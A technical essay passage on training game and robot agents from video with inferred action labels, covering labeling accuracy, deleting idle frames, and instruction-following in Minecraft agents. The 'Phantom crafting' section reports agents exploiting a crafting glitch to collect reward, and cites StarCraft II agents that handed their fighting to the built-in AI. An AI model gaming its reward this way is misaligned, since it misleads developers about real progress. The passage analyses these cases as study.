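Suppose $r$ is 5%, so that pauses last one second on average, and $q$ is 2.7%. The player is then idle 35% of the time. A clone that copies $q$ correctly but starts again with a probability of only 1% is idle 73% of the time, and one that starts again with a probability of 0.14% is idle 95% of the time. Training does little to prevent the first error, because predicting "nothing" with 99% probability instead of 95% during a pause adds only about 0.04 nats per idle frame to the cloning loss.

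The end of a pause is hard to predict because the frames seldom show why the player stopped. A player who is waiting for a furnace, deciding what to build or out of the room can produce the same still picture. A furnace in view visibly changes when it finishes, but nothing on screen shows why a player stops thinking or comes back. A clone may also treat its own stillness as evidence that the player has left, much as the imitator at the slot machines treated its own choices as evidence of what an expert knew.

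Predicting keys separately was probably one reason the policy often did nothing. Baker and colleagues removed every null action from the training data, then compared a policy that predicted keys separately with one that predicted them jointly. The policy with separate keys still did nothing far more often than the joint one, because sometimes every key happened to come out as "not pressed".

This behavior can also arise without inferred labels. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that robot policies trained on expert demonstrations stalled for long periods, particularly at delicate points where the experts had paused or made only small movements.

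OpenAI's remedy was to delete frames with null actions. Baker and colleagues compared deleting none, all, only runs of at least three frames (0.15 seconds), and only runs of at least 21 frames (about a second). Deletion generally raised crafting rates, and the three-frame rule did slightly better than the other two deletion rules. They had already trained their largest models with every null action deleted before they found this out, and retraining them would have cost too much.

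Those models had no example of when to do nothing in 70,000 hours of video, so training pushed the probability of a null action toward zero. Such an agent can still look around while it waits, which is harmless next to a furnace but riskier at the edge of a cliff. Deletion also joins the frames on either side of a pause, so ore seems to turn into iron instantly and the policy can't learn how long smelting takes. Baker and colleagues judged deletion mainly by crafting rates, which favor agents that keep acting, and did not report a test of whether their agents could wait when they needed to.

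Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, had this problem in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. About half the actions in their demonstrations were null, but deleting all of them interfered with useful waiting, such as sheltering from hostile creatures. They therefore deleted pauses shorter than 20 steps, along with all actions during sleep, and kept the longer pauses. Null actions fell to 3% of the data, and the clone performed better than with no deletion. By contrast, the three-frame rule in Minecraft keeps the shortest pauses and deletes the rest.

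It isn't clear that the Crafter rule would work on internet video. The demonstrators in Crafter were trained programs, so a long pause in their play is probably part of the game. But a person who stands still for a minute in Minecraft may be hiding from a monster or answering the door, and a rule based only on the length of the pause can't reliably separate the two cases.

Developers still delete pauses from training data. *SCAP* (2026), which trains robot arms, removes every step at which the joints and gripper barely move, however short the pause, even around the moment when the gripper opens or closes. As a result, a sequence of 32 actions in its training data no longer covers a fixed amount of time.

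Deleting null actions is more complicated with unlabeled video because the null actions are themselves inferred. *CLAW* (2026) examined recorded play in Crafter and found that some commands changed almost nothing on screen, while the picture changed a lot during some null actions. If a Minecraft player tries to open a door that won't open, the labeling model may infer a null action. The developer then deletes the frame, which removes the only trace of the attempt.

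### How much reference play is enough

Baker and colleagues also tested how much label quality matters. They trained a series of labeling models on increasing amounts of reference play and used each one to label the same roughly 3,000 hours of web video. This footage was the first five minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested that the player was starting a new world. They then cloned a policy from each set of labels.

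The policies crafted nothing when the labeling model was trained on less than 10 hours of reference play. They began to make crafting tables, which players need for most tools, once it was trained on at least 50 hours. Crafting rates rose quickly up to 100 hours and then leveled off, and Baker and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to noise. A hundred hours of reference play would have cost about $2,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the amount they used.

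On an optimistic reading, a policy can learn well from mediocre labels, even for a fairly demanding task like crafting. A skilled player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table from scratch, some of which involve dragging small items to exact positions in a window. More reference play made the labels more accurate, but beyond 100 hours the policies did not craft noticeably more, so the remaining errors may have averaged out. There is also a strong practical case for accepting some errors, because policies cloned from inferred actions began to make crafting tables once they had more than 5,000 hours of video, while policies cloned directly from up to 1,000 hours of recorded actions made none without further training.

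However, the leveling off could be due to a shortage of training video. The policies in this experiment learned from less than a twentieth of the available video, which may have limited them more than the labels did. Better labels might still have helped a policy trained on more video.

The larger problem is that item counts reveal only labeling errors that affect the number of items. An agent that sometimes throws away its sword can craft as many tables as one that doesn't. The counts also wouldn't show whether an agent opens its own chests or a neighbor's. The opening minutes of a new world are also an especially forgiving test, since the player has almost nothing to lose.

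The labeling model has the least data on rare actions. An action that players take once every ten hours would appear about 10 times in 100 hours of reference play, about 200 times in the full 1,962 hours, and about 7,000 times in the web videos. If the labeling model mislabels it every time, the policy is trained on about 7,000 consistent examples of the wrong action. This error would not change the crafting rates unless the action was part of crafting.

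### When the two losses moved apart

During the main training run, Baker and colleagues tracked how well the policy predicted two sets of actions it had not trained on. One was the inferred actions for held-out web videos, and the other was the freelancers' recorded actions. The loss on the inferred actions kept falling, but the loss on the recorded actions began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data.

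The falling loss makes it unlikely that the policy had merely memorized its training videos. But the loss measures how closely the policy matches the actions inferred by the labeling model, which may differ from what the players actually did.

The policy's play in the game did not seem to get worse. Crafting rates did not drop noticeably, and the longer the policy had trained on web video, the better it did after further training on recordings of freelancers building houses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the freelancers may have played differently from people on the web, or that the web videos looked different from the recordings. Brightness did differ, for example, because the recording software kept the game at its darkest setting, while many people who post videos use a brighter one.

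Video PreTraining compared policies with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. Larger policies predicted the inferred actions better but the recorded actions worse, and the smallest policy crafted the most. The largest had trained for twice as many passes as the other two, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size, but the two smaller policies had equal training and showed the same pattern.

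After only a few steps of further training on the house-building recordings, all three policies predicted the freelancers' other recorded play much better, and their order reversed, with the largest now doing best. Baker and colleagues think the larger policies had become too attuned to the look of web video. They suggest that a little training on the house-building recordings, which came from the same version of the game as the tests, let these policies adjust and use their better knowledge of Minecraft, but they describe this evidence as "not conclusive".

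The quick recovery fits the paper's explanation, but the experiment does not rule out that the larger policies had overfitted to the labeling model's consistent mistakes. A larger policy can copy the inferred labels more exactly, including those mistakes. This would lower its loss on inferred actions and raise its loss on recorded actions, as happened in the experiment. The house-building recordings looked different from the web videos, but they also had different players and used recorded actions instead of inferred ones. Further training on them could have corrected mistakes learned from the labeling model while also adjusting the policy to a darker picture.

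Pillai and colleagues suspect that their labeling model for the racing game *Trackmania* had partly learned what players usually do instead of reading the keys from the frames. It was only slightly better at identifying key presses than a typical cloned policy was at predicting them, with F1 scores of 0.92 against about 0.9 for accelerating and 0.87 against about 0.8 for steering. OpenAI's labeling model had a much clearer advantage over cloning, so it probably relied less on players' habits, but that comparison also used the freelancers' play and not web video.

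Deleting the null actions could also have contributed. If the recorded play used for this measurement still contained pauses, a policy trained to always act would have been wrong on about a third of the frames, and its loss would have risen as it became more confident.

Recording the same freelancers again with the brightness, textures and video compression common on the web would be one way to separate these explanations. Their actions would still be recorded, and only the look of the footage would change. If the loss on recorded actions rose during training on this footage too, visual differences could not be the whole explanation.

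## Minecraft: what agents trained on inferred actions did

The losses from OpenAI's training run could not show whether the policy had learned the labeling model's mistakes. Another approach is to take a mistake an agent made and ask whether it would have made the same one after training on recorded actions. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording enough play to test this directly would have cost millions of dollars. But OpenAI's agents and the later agents built from them trained on different mixtures of inferred actions, recorded actions and reward, and comparing them gives some of the same information.

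OpenAI trained its base policy to imitate the play in the 70,000 hours of web video. It then trained that policy further on web videos of the first few minutes of play to make the early-game model, and separately on recordings of freelancers building houses to make the house-building model. OpenAI next trained the early-game model with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The resulting diamond agent earned reward by collecting the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe.

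Two later agents can follow instructions. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built the agent in *STEVE-1* by training one of OpenAI's clones further, mostly on the freelancers' recordings. The agent in *GROOT* uses part of OpenAI's network design, but its developers trained it from scratch on those recordings alone.

| Agent | Cloned inferred actions | Cloned recorded actions | Trained for reward |
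|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Yes | No | No |
| Early-game model | Yes | No | No |
| House-building model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamond agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| STEVE-1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GROOT | No | Yes | No |

### Looted chests and a villager under leaves

The base policy sometimes found villages and took rare items from the chests there. Baker and colleagues report that the house-building model raided villages more often. Computer-controlled villagers live there, but looting the villages is ordinary play. One task in *GROOT*'s benchmark is to rush into a villager's house, open a chest and take the treasure. The house-building model had trained on recorded actions, so inferred labels probably didn't cause the more frequent raiding.

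*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports behavior that is harder to attribute to imitation. The researchers studied the diamond agent, which starts its games by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. Image-recognition models often rely on incidental features, so the researchers looked for a scene in which the agent would mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk.

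The researchers first tried to find a natural example among villagers standing under leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked, but the villagers quickly ran away and it stopped. The researchers then held a villager in place with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above it. The agent punched this villager to death, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes.

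Jucys and colleagues call the example "contrived" and compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat, because they tested only one trained agent. Retraining it from a different random starting point might have produced an agent that leaves the villager alone. The same agent also behaved differently from run to run. When they placed one villager under leaves to its left and another to its right, it went each way in about half of roughly 100 runs. In a few runs it ignored both and headed for real trees, and once it turned around and went the other way.

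Inferred labels are an unlikely cause. To collect a log, a player has to hold down the left mouse button for three seconds while facing the trunk, which is one of the easiest actions in the game to label. The policy therefore probably learned from correct labels that players attack trunks, then failed to tell a trunk from a villager in a 128-by-128-pixel image. A policy trained on recorded actions would receive the same images and could make the same mistake. A labeling error could also teach the policy to hit villagers. Players trade with villagers by pressing the right mouse button, and the labeling model might sometimes infer the left button instead. But the policy would then hit villagers in the open as well, so a useful control would be to test it with a villager held still away from any leaves.

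The reward is a more likely cause. The diamond agent practiced for more than 230,000 hours of game time. It earned an eighth of a point for each of its first eight logs and lost nothing for hitting a villager. In ordinary worlds, nearly everything that looks like a trunk is one, so attacking anything that loosely resembles a trunk tends to earn reward. According to *GROOT*, the diamond agent first looks for trees wherever it starts, and has lost most of the skills it doesn't need for diamonds. Testing the base policy, the early-game model and GROOT with the same trapped villager would help to separate the effect of the reward from that of the labels.

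Jucys and colleagues describe the killing as goal misgeneralization, but their evidence also fits an agent that was still seeking wood and mistook the villager for part of a tree. Their saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture influences the output, suggested that from a distance the agent responded more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk. In one episode it punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs. Getting wood and hitting whatever was under the leaves required the same actions during training, so training did not favor one over the other.

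The agent assigned a lower probability to attacking the villager than it does to attacking a real tree, which is often above 99.99%. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack to which the agent assigned a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it later got stuck trying to dig down through grass.

### Phantom crafting

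Phantom crafting is more clearly the fault of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. Clicking an item in Minecraft's recipe book moves the ingredients into the crafting grid. If a player clicks an item and closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use this phantom item, the ingredients remain unused, and the game doesn't record a crafting event, but OpenAI's reward function treated the item as obtained.

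An agent that began reinforcement learning directly from the base policy learned to collect rewards in this way. For example, it got the reward for a crafting table but then had no table to make a wooden pickaxe on.

The base policy had learned from people, who make real tables because they need them for the next step. However, it seldom got that far itself. OpenAI's main version made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the freelancers, and never went on to make a tool. Suppose that a real table leads, with probability $p$, to four more points: one each for a wooden pickaxe, a supply of cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. A phantom table is then worth 1 point, and a real one is worth

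$$1 + 4p$$

If $p$ is 1%, the real table is worth only 0.04 points more, and it takes longer to make. If $p$ is 50%, it is worth 2 points more, so the shortcut is clearly worse.

Baker and colleagues also penalized the agent for departing from the policy it started with. They reduced the weight of this penalty slightly after each of some 4,000 rounds of training, to about 14% of its initial value, so that the reward would eventually outweigh the penalty. Starting from a policy cloned from people makes odd shortcuts less likely to turn up, but training can still strengthen one that does turn up and earns reward.

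Phantom crafting did not occur when reinforcement learning began from the early-game model. That model's extra training videos mostly showed players gathering wood and making tables and simple tools. The OpenAI researchers think these videos made it more likely to craft properly, meaning a higher $p$ in the example. Even before reinforcement learning, it made 2.5 times as many tables as the base policy. After reinforcement learning, the resulting diamond agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games, compared with 57% for human players with the same goal.

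This comparison is evidence against inferred labels as the cause of phantom crafting. The early-game videos came from the same web collection and were labeled by the same model, yet only one of the two agents took up phantom crafting. Agents that learn without any human play also exploit such gaps. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that left the area where the training software controlled them, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

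Label errors could still have helped the agent find the glitch by accident, since the glitch depends on closing the inventory too soon. If the labeling model placed that key press a few frames early, agents trained on its labels would sometimes trigger the glitch just by imitating. The freelancers' recordings contain the true timing of key presses, so OpenAI could check this.

It is less clear how much damage phantom crafting did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected it was the main reason the agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the base policy got as far as making furnaces and mining iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe. They thought the agent failed to smelt the iron because the base policy had only a tiny chance of doing so unaided.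 The two accounts may describe different training runs.

### Asking for a wooden pickaxe

None of these agents could take instructions, so Baker and colleagues tried to train one that could, using the players' own commentary. People who post Minecraft videos often announce what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the web video had captions. The researchers cut this video into 30-second pieces and attached all of a piece's captions, plus the line before and the line after, to every frame in it. They then trained a base policy further with this text as an extra input.

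They then tested the agent on sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds", running 1,000 five-minute games for each. It traveled farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water, and it collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. They could not get it to gather flowers or hunt, and saw no convincing sign that asking for a house brought it closer to building one. In another test, they opened a crafting window, supplied materials and asked for a particular item, but the request had no significant effect on what the agent made. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and they asked for a wooden one, a weaker tool, it often made the stone one anyway.

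The agent was following the players' habits. Someone who can make a stone pickaxe rarely bothers with a wooden one. Suppose that 95% of players in this situation make the stone one (odds of 19 to 1), and that the words "wooden pickaxe" are three times as likely to appear in the captions when the player is about to make a wooden one. By Bayes' rule, the words reduce the odds to 19 to 3, so a perfect clone still makes the stone pickaxe 86% of the time. Captions are probably a weak signal because players also talk about what they did earlier, what they will do later, and things unrelated to the game. This training teaches the agent to predict what a player would do after saying those words, not to obey them.

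Training on recorded actions instead of inferred ones would not have changed how likely the agent was to pick up the habit, because the players in the videos really have it. Two later agents provide some evidence for this. Their developers trained both with ordinary behavioral cloning and added a goal as an input.

For STEVE-1, Lifshitz and colleagues picked random moments in a recording, summarized 16 frames of video (0.8 seconds) at each one as a goal, and trained the policy to predict the actions that had led up to it. Training therefore treats every outcome as if the player had intended it. If a player falls into a ravine on the way home, the bottom of the ravine may become the goal of the preceding steps. This is a sound way to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, but it doesn't reveal what the player wanted. A second model turns written instructions into goals of this kind. STEVE-1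 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, and the computing for its extra training cost only $60.

Even so, Lifshitz and colleagues found that the policy often ignored its instruction and acted out of habit. Their remedy was to compute the policy's scores for each action twice, with and without the goal, and exaggerate the difference:

$$(1+\lambda)\, f(a \mid g) - \lambda\, f(a)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $g$ is the goal, $f$ is the score, which is the logarithm of the action's probability up to a constant, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of exaggeration. In the pickaxe example, the odds of the stone pickaxe become 19 to $3^{1+\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, the agent still makes the stone pickaxe 55% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 6.5, roughly the value used for STEVE-1, the agent makes it less than 1% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ makes the agent respond more strongly to its goal input,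 but it amplifies a misread goal as much as a correct one.

STEVE-1 learned to follow goals from 39 million frames of freelancers' play and 15 million frames of play by OpenAI's agents. The actions in both sets are known exactly, so inferred actions can't have directly harmed this stage of training, but they could have shaped the behavior STEVE-1 started with. GROOT is a better test because it never trained on inferred actions.

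GROOT takes its goal from an example clip of 6.4 seconds. One network compresses a clip into a code, and the policy learns to reproduce the clip's actions from the frames and the code. Training uses no descriptions of what the clips show. On a benchmark of 30 tasks, human judges rated GROOT well below human players but far enough above STEVE-1 to win about 70% of comparisons between the two. In a separate test, the developers gave each agent a diamond pickaxe and the task of digging down to a certain depth and then tunneling sideways. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs. STEVE-1 found none, because it couldn't keep to the right depth. Its goals cover less than a second of video, which can show a tunnel without showing that the player is trying to stay level.

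In some tasks, such as making obsidian, GROOT kept wandering off, which its developers attribute to a bias picked up in training. They reduced the problem with the same kind of exaggeration as in STEVE-1, using a clip of someone traveling around in place of the missing goal. *GROOT* also reports that the agent is quite sensitive to the choice of example clip, perhaps because its codes don't fully match what people mean by a clip. For the benchmark, three players recorded two clips per task and the developers chose the most relevant one, so the scores show how well the agent does with a good example. Some clips of different activities also ended up with similar codes. The developers suggest that this happens when the activities involve similar behavior, such as the repeated attacks used both to chop trees and to harvest crops. GROOT learned only from recorded actions, so inferred labels can't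 have caused any of these problems.

Later projects give agents more information about goals. *GROOT-2* (2024) attributes the ambiguity of such codes to the lack of human guidance in training data without text, and adds a limited amount of guidance. Its method still needs data with actions, so it can't learn from unlabeled video. The policy in *Optimus-2* (2025) receives a written goal along with the frames. *AceAction-5M* (2026) annotates demonstrations with the overall goal, the current stage and the immediate skill, which should help an agent learn when to move from one step to the next. The paper also describes SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, as handling complex and chained instructions.

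A high success rate doesn't show that an agent has understood the limits of an instruction. *GROOT* tests wood collection by placing the agent, holding an iron axe, in a forest, where any sensible reading of the task means chopping trees. When Jucys and colleagues briefly tried STEVE-1, they easily got it to chop up village houses. Houses contain wood too, so an agent whose goal is wood has no reason to leave them alone, even if its training labels were correct and it doesn't mistake one object for another.

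## Many games: reading on-screen controllers and using one labeling model for all

OpenAI's reference data cost about $40,000 and covered a single game. At that price, a thousand games would cost $40 million. Developers can label video of many games more cheaply in two ways. Some players display their controller on screen, so a model can detect which buttons they press from the picture. For other videos, a developer can record a modest amount of play in several games, train one labeling model on all of it, and hope that the model also works on games it has never seen.

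### Reading the controller

An on-screen controller is a small picture of a gamepad, usually in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as the player presses it. For *NitroGen*, a project by NVIDIA and several universities, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 creators. To locate the gamepad, they compared 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers and accepted a match if at least 20 distinctive points lined up. They then cropped the video to the gamepad and gave each pair of consecutive frames to a model that output the buttons pressed and the position of each stick. To train this model, they pasted gamepads with random buttons pressed onto game footage, which gave them 8 million frames with known controller inputs.

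This avoids the ambiguity in the permission dialog example, because the on-screen controller would show which button closed the dialog. The button presses in the training frames were random, so the model can't use players' habits to guess the button when the picture is unclear.

Magne and colleagues tested the model on their own recordings of six games, varying the gamepad's type, size and transparency. Its predictions of stick positions had an average $R^2$ of 0.84, and its "button accuracy per frame" averaged 96%. As with OpenAI's 90.6%, it is unclear how this figure was calculated. If it is an average over the 16 buttons and players hold down one at a time, a model that never predicted a press would score 94%. If a frame counts as correct only when all 16 buttons are right, 96% is very good.

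A policy trained on all 71,000 hours was idle too often, like OpenAI's early clones. Its labels came from an on-screen display of the controller, so errors in inferring actions from their effects can't have caused the problem. Magne and colleagues kept only the stretches in which the player was pressing something or moving a stick at least half the time. That left about 40,000 hours covering more than 1,000 games. The rule keeps short pauses in busy play but removes long waits, such as hiding until a guard has passed.

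They also masked the gamepad in the frames they gave to the policy. Otherwise, as in the brake light example, the policy could have learned to copy the display, which wouldn't be there when it played by itself.

### Late displays and unusual players

The on-screen controller lags slightly behind the player's hands. If it is three frames late and a player rolls aside whenever an enemy raises a sword, the label "roll" falls on a frame where the character is already rolling. NitroGen sees one frame and outputs the next 16 actions, so it can still learn that a roll follows a raised sword, but it will roll three frames late. Shifting the labels earlier would correct a known, constant delay, but the delay may differ between creators' equipment, and the accuracy test on the researchers' own recordings doesn't measure it.

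The people who show their controllers are also not typical players. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, often by skipping conversations and exploiting glitches. It has since spread to casual players, and Magne and colleagues tried to include a range of skill levels. Still, an agent that runs past a character asking for help may be correctly imitating a speedrunner. The games are unevenly represented too, and those played with a keyboard are scarce. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the data.

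To test NitroGen on a new game, Magne and colleagues left one game out of its training, then trained it further on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on the new game. NitroGen's success rate was on average 10% higher, in relative terms, in a top-down game with randomly generated levels, and 25% higher in a 3D role-playing game. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the advantage was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Because NitroGen was trained on each new game before being tested, these results don't show that it can play a new game without further training.

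In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran NitroGen on two other benchmarks without such training. It failed all 2,400 attempts at 300 Minecraft tasks and succeeded in 8.8% of attempts at 170 tasks in other games. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, had success rates of 9.2% and 10.4%. These results are weak evidence about the quality of NitroGen's labels, because NitroGen can't take instructions and so couldn't be told which Minecraft task to do.

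### One labeling model for twenty games

Most videos show no controller. For *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in one month across 31 games and applications, using software that logged the keyboard and mouse along with the screen. The researchers trained a general labeling model on 259 of those hours, from 20 games, for about $800 in computing.

The general labeling model outputs a sequence of key presses, key releases and mouse events, each with its own time, and sees 100 milliseconds of video beyond the moment it is labeling. Without those 100 milliseconds, its average keyboard accuracy fell from 73% to 39%, and its mouse movements bore almost no relation to the real ones. OpenAI's labeling model usually saw at least 1.6 seconds ahead, so it could use many of an action's effects that appear too late for the general model to see. The general model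 also takes its own earlier outputs as input, so when it labels a web video, it uses any wrong key press it has predicted to produce the next label.

Choi and colleagues compared the general model with specialists, each trained on one game:

| Game | Seen by the general model in training | Keyboard accuracy, specialist | Keyboard accuracy, general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brotato | Yes | 29% | 86% |
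| Apex Legends | Yes | 67% | 77% |
| Stardew Valley | Yes | 69% | 74% |
| Core Keeper | Yes | 69% | 70% |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Yes | 58% | 70% |
| Minecraft | Yes | 54% | 61% |
| Battlefield 6 | No | 62% | 48% |
| Ogu and the Secret Forest | No | 12% | 28% |

Training on many games improved results on all six familiar ones. The paper's summary overstates the results on unseen games. Choi and colleagues write that the general model reached 63% on Battlefield 6, but their detailed results give 48%, and 59% after further training on the game. Pillai and colleagues repeat the 63% figure. On Ogu, the general model did more than twice as well as the specialist but was still wrong almost three times out of four.

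The general model also got the size of mouse movements in Battlefield 6 wrong by a factor of more than three. Players set their own mouse sensitivity, so the same turn of the view can come from a small hand movement or a large one, and the frames show only the turn. When Choi and colleagues first gave the model a short stretch of recorded play, the error fell to between 5% and 7%. But people who post videos don't supply such a recording, so this fix isn't available for most of the footage that needs labels.

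Even the figures for familiar games may be too favorable, because most moments contain no key press or release. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2026) rescored the released model on six games in 50-millisecond slices. The model matched the keyboard record exactly in 70% of all slices, but in only 16% of those where the player or the model pressed or released a key. For mouse buttons, the figure dropped from 96% to 26%.

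Choi and colleagues published averages for their six familiar games of 73% for the keyboard and 96% for mouse buttons. These are close to the higher figures, even though the method they describe excludes empty slices. Zhou and colleagues do not claim to know how the published figures were produced. Their own 16% is a strict measure, since a press that the model places one slice late counts as two wrong slices, so it doesn't mean that the model misreads 84% of key presses. But a developer can't tell from the published accuracies how often the model gets a press right.

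Pillai and colleagues describe errors that don't show up in an average. Their labeling model for Cyberpunk 2077 sometimes mistook walking backward for walking forward. Their Trackmania model mistook a car reversing to the right, away from a barrier, for one driving forward to the left. It also missed a player braking in midair, which has no immediate visible effect. Each game had its own model, so mixing games did not cause these errors.

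### From games to robots

Choi and colleagues used the general model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video. All of it came from the 20 games in the model's training data, so their later results don't show what happens when an agent learns from labels for games the model wasn't trained on.

They then trained the same one-billion-parameter network for robot tasks after three kinds of earlier training: no gameplay, the recorded play alone, and the labeled YouTube video followed by the recorded play.

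| Robot test | No gameplay | Recorded play | Inferred and recorded play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects (LIBERO, simulated) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Handling objects (Meta-World, simulated) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Picking up a cube (real arm) | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Navigation (CANVAS, simulated) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

Adding the YouTube video improved results on navigation but worsened them on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise human actions, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. That is plausible, because a slightly mistimed key press matters less for finding a route than for closing a gripper. But the YouTube video differed from the recordings in more than its labels, since it was also more compressed, had different players and added four times as much footage.

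Training on gameplay can make a robot worse at some tasks even when the actions are recorded rather than inferred. Zhou and colleagues trained a different robot model using only the recorded play from the same collection. Its overall success on LIBERO rose from 85.9% to 90.6%, but it got worse at 10 of the 40 tasks. For example, its successes at putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 in 50 attempts to 24. To measure how much of the loss in the D2E experiment came from the labels, researchers could record the actions of some YouTube players, then train once on those and once on actions inferred from the same video.

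### The same key in another game

In Cyberpunk 2077, the space bar makes the character jump. In Trackmania, it sends the car back to the start. Suppose a developer labels video of both games perfectly and clones a policy from it. The policy learns a blend of what players do in each game $g$, weighted by how much the current picture $o$ looks like that game:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_g P(g \mid o)\, \pi_g(a \mid o)$$

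The developer now puts the agent in a new game, a race on foot through a futuristic city. As in Trackmania, the space bar restarts the race. The agent reaches a low barrier, and the scene looks 80% like Cyberpunk and 20% like Trackmania. If players press the space bar at such a barrier 60% of the time in Cyberpunk and 1% of the time in Trackmania, the agent presses it with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.48$$

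With five barriers on the course, the agent has about a 4% chance of passing them all without restarting. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on a labeling error. The players pressed the space bar to jump over barriers, but the agent has learned only to press it when it reaches one. Training on recorded actions instead of inferred ones would lead to the same behavior, because the agent still wouldn't know what the key does, as the players did.

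NitroGen uses one layout of 16 buttons and two sticks for every game. This makes it easy to transfer skills between games, but also to assume that a button does the same thing in a new game when it doesn't. NitroGen's small advantage on game-specific tasks is consistent with this problem, although those tasks may also have been unlike anything in its training data.

A button can also do different things within one game, because players can remap their controls. If a player has swapped the buttons for jumping and dodging, a model that reads the on-screen controller will correctly label each of the player's jumps with the standard dodge button. An agent that learns from these labels and plays with the standard controls will dodge when it should jump. An inverse dynamics model trained on standard controls would instead label the jumps with the standard jump button. The player didn't press that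 button, but an agent that learns from these labels will jump when it should.

If many people play a game, one player's unusual controls have little influence. NitroGen's videos cover more than 1,000 games but come from only 818 creators, so the footage for some games probably comes from very few people, and one person's settings could dominate the data. Running both kinds of labeling model on the same videos could reveal unusual controls. If their labels for the jump button differ throughout one creator's videos but match everywhere else, that creator has probably remapped it.

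A more direct remedy for differences between games is to tell the agent what the controls do. For their training data, Ouyang and colleagues had a language model write a profile of each game, including its rules and controls. The Cyberpunk profile lists Shift as the key for sprinting. In their example from the fantasy game Elden Ring, the player holds Shift while clicking the left mouse button to make a heavy attack. An agent that has read the right profile has a way to tell these uses apart, as long as the people it learned from kept the standard controls.

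## Latent actions: action codes learned without any recorded actions

The labeling models for games all output keys, mouse movements or gamepad buttons. A video of someone chopping vegetables involves no such controls, and a robot that learns from it will have controls of its own. Latent-action methods first learn codes for the changes between frames, then use a small set of recorded actions to translate those codes into commands. This greatly reduces the recording needed. However, a picture also changes when a curtain moves or someone walks past, and training on video alone doesn't separate these changes from the ones the demonstrator caused.

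### Learning the codes

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced LAPO, short for latent action policies, which many later systems build on. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder takes in the frames before and after a step, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z_t$, which is a short list of numbers.
2. A forward model takes in $o_t$ and $z_t$ and tries to rebuild $o_{t+1}$. The encoder and the forward model train together.
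3. A policy learns to predict $z_t$ from the current frame. This is behavioral cloning with codes in place of actions.
4. A small network, the decoder, learns from a few recorded actions which command goes with which code.

With $e$ for the encoder and $f$ for the forward model, the first two steps minimize the squared error of the rebuilt frame:

$$\lVert f(o_t, z_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = e(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

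The encoder sees the next frame, so it could put that frame in the code for the forward model to copy. To prevent this, Schmidt and Jiang kept the code small and rounded it to entries from a limited list. The forward model already has the current frame, so a small code is most useful if it describes what has changed. In a simple game, the most compact description of the change is often the button the player pressed.

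Schmidt and Jiang tested this on the 16 Procgen games with 8 million frames of play by trained agents. In most games, the codes formed clusters that matched the buttons, although the encoder received no button data. When the decoder was trained on fewer than 256 recorded steps, the resulting agents matched agents that had learned by trial and error for 4 million steps.

The clusters were more fragmented in games where the view follows the character, such as CoinRun. New scenery enters the picture as the character moves, and the forward model can't predict what it looks like, so the code has to include that information. Schmidt and Jiang also point out that the codes represent the visible effects of an action, not the action itself, so if the effect appears late, the code does too.

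*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to robots with a system called LAPA. Its encoder sorts every change into one of 4,096 codes. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to predict the code from a frame and a written instruction. The researchers then replaced the model's output layer and trained it further on recorded robot actions from 150 demonstrations per task. With video of people handling everyday objects (220,000 clips), the robot arm had an average success rate of 34% on three tabletop tasks, compared with 21% without any video. OpenVLA, which had first trained on recorded actions from a different robot arm, reached 31%.

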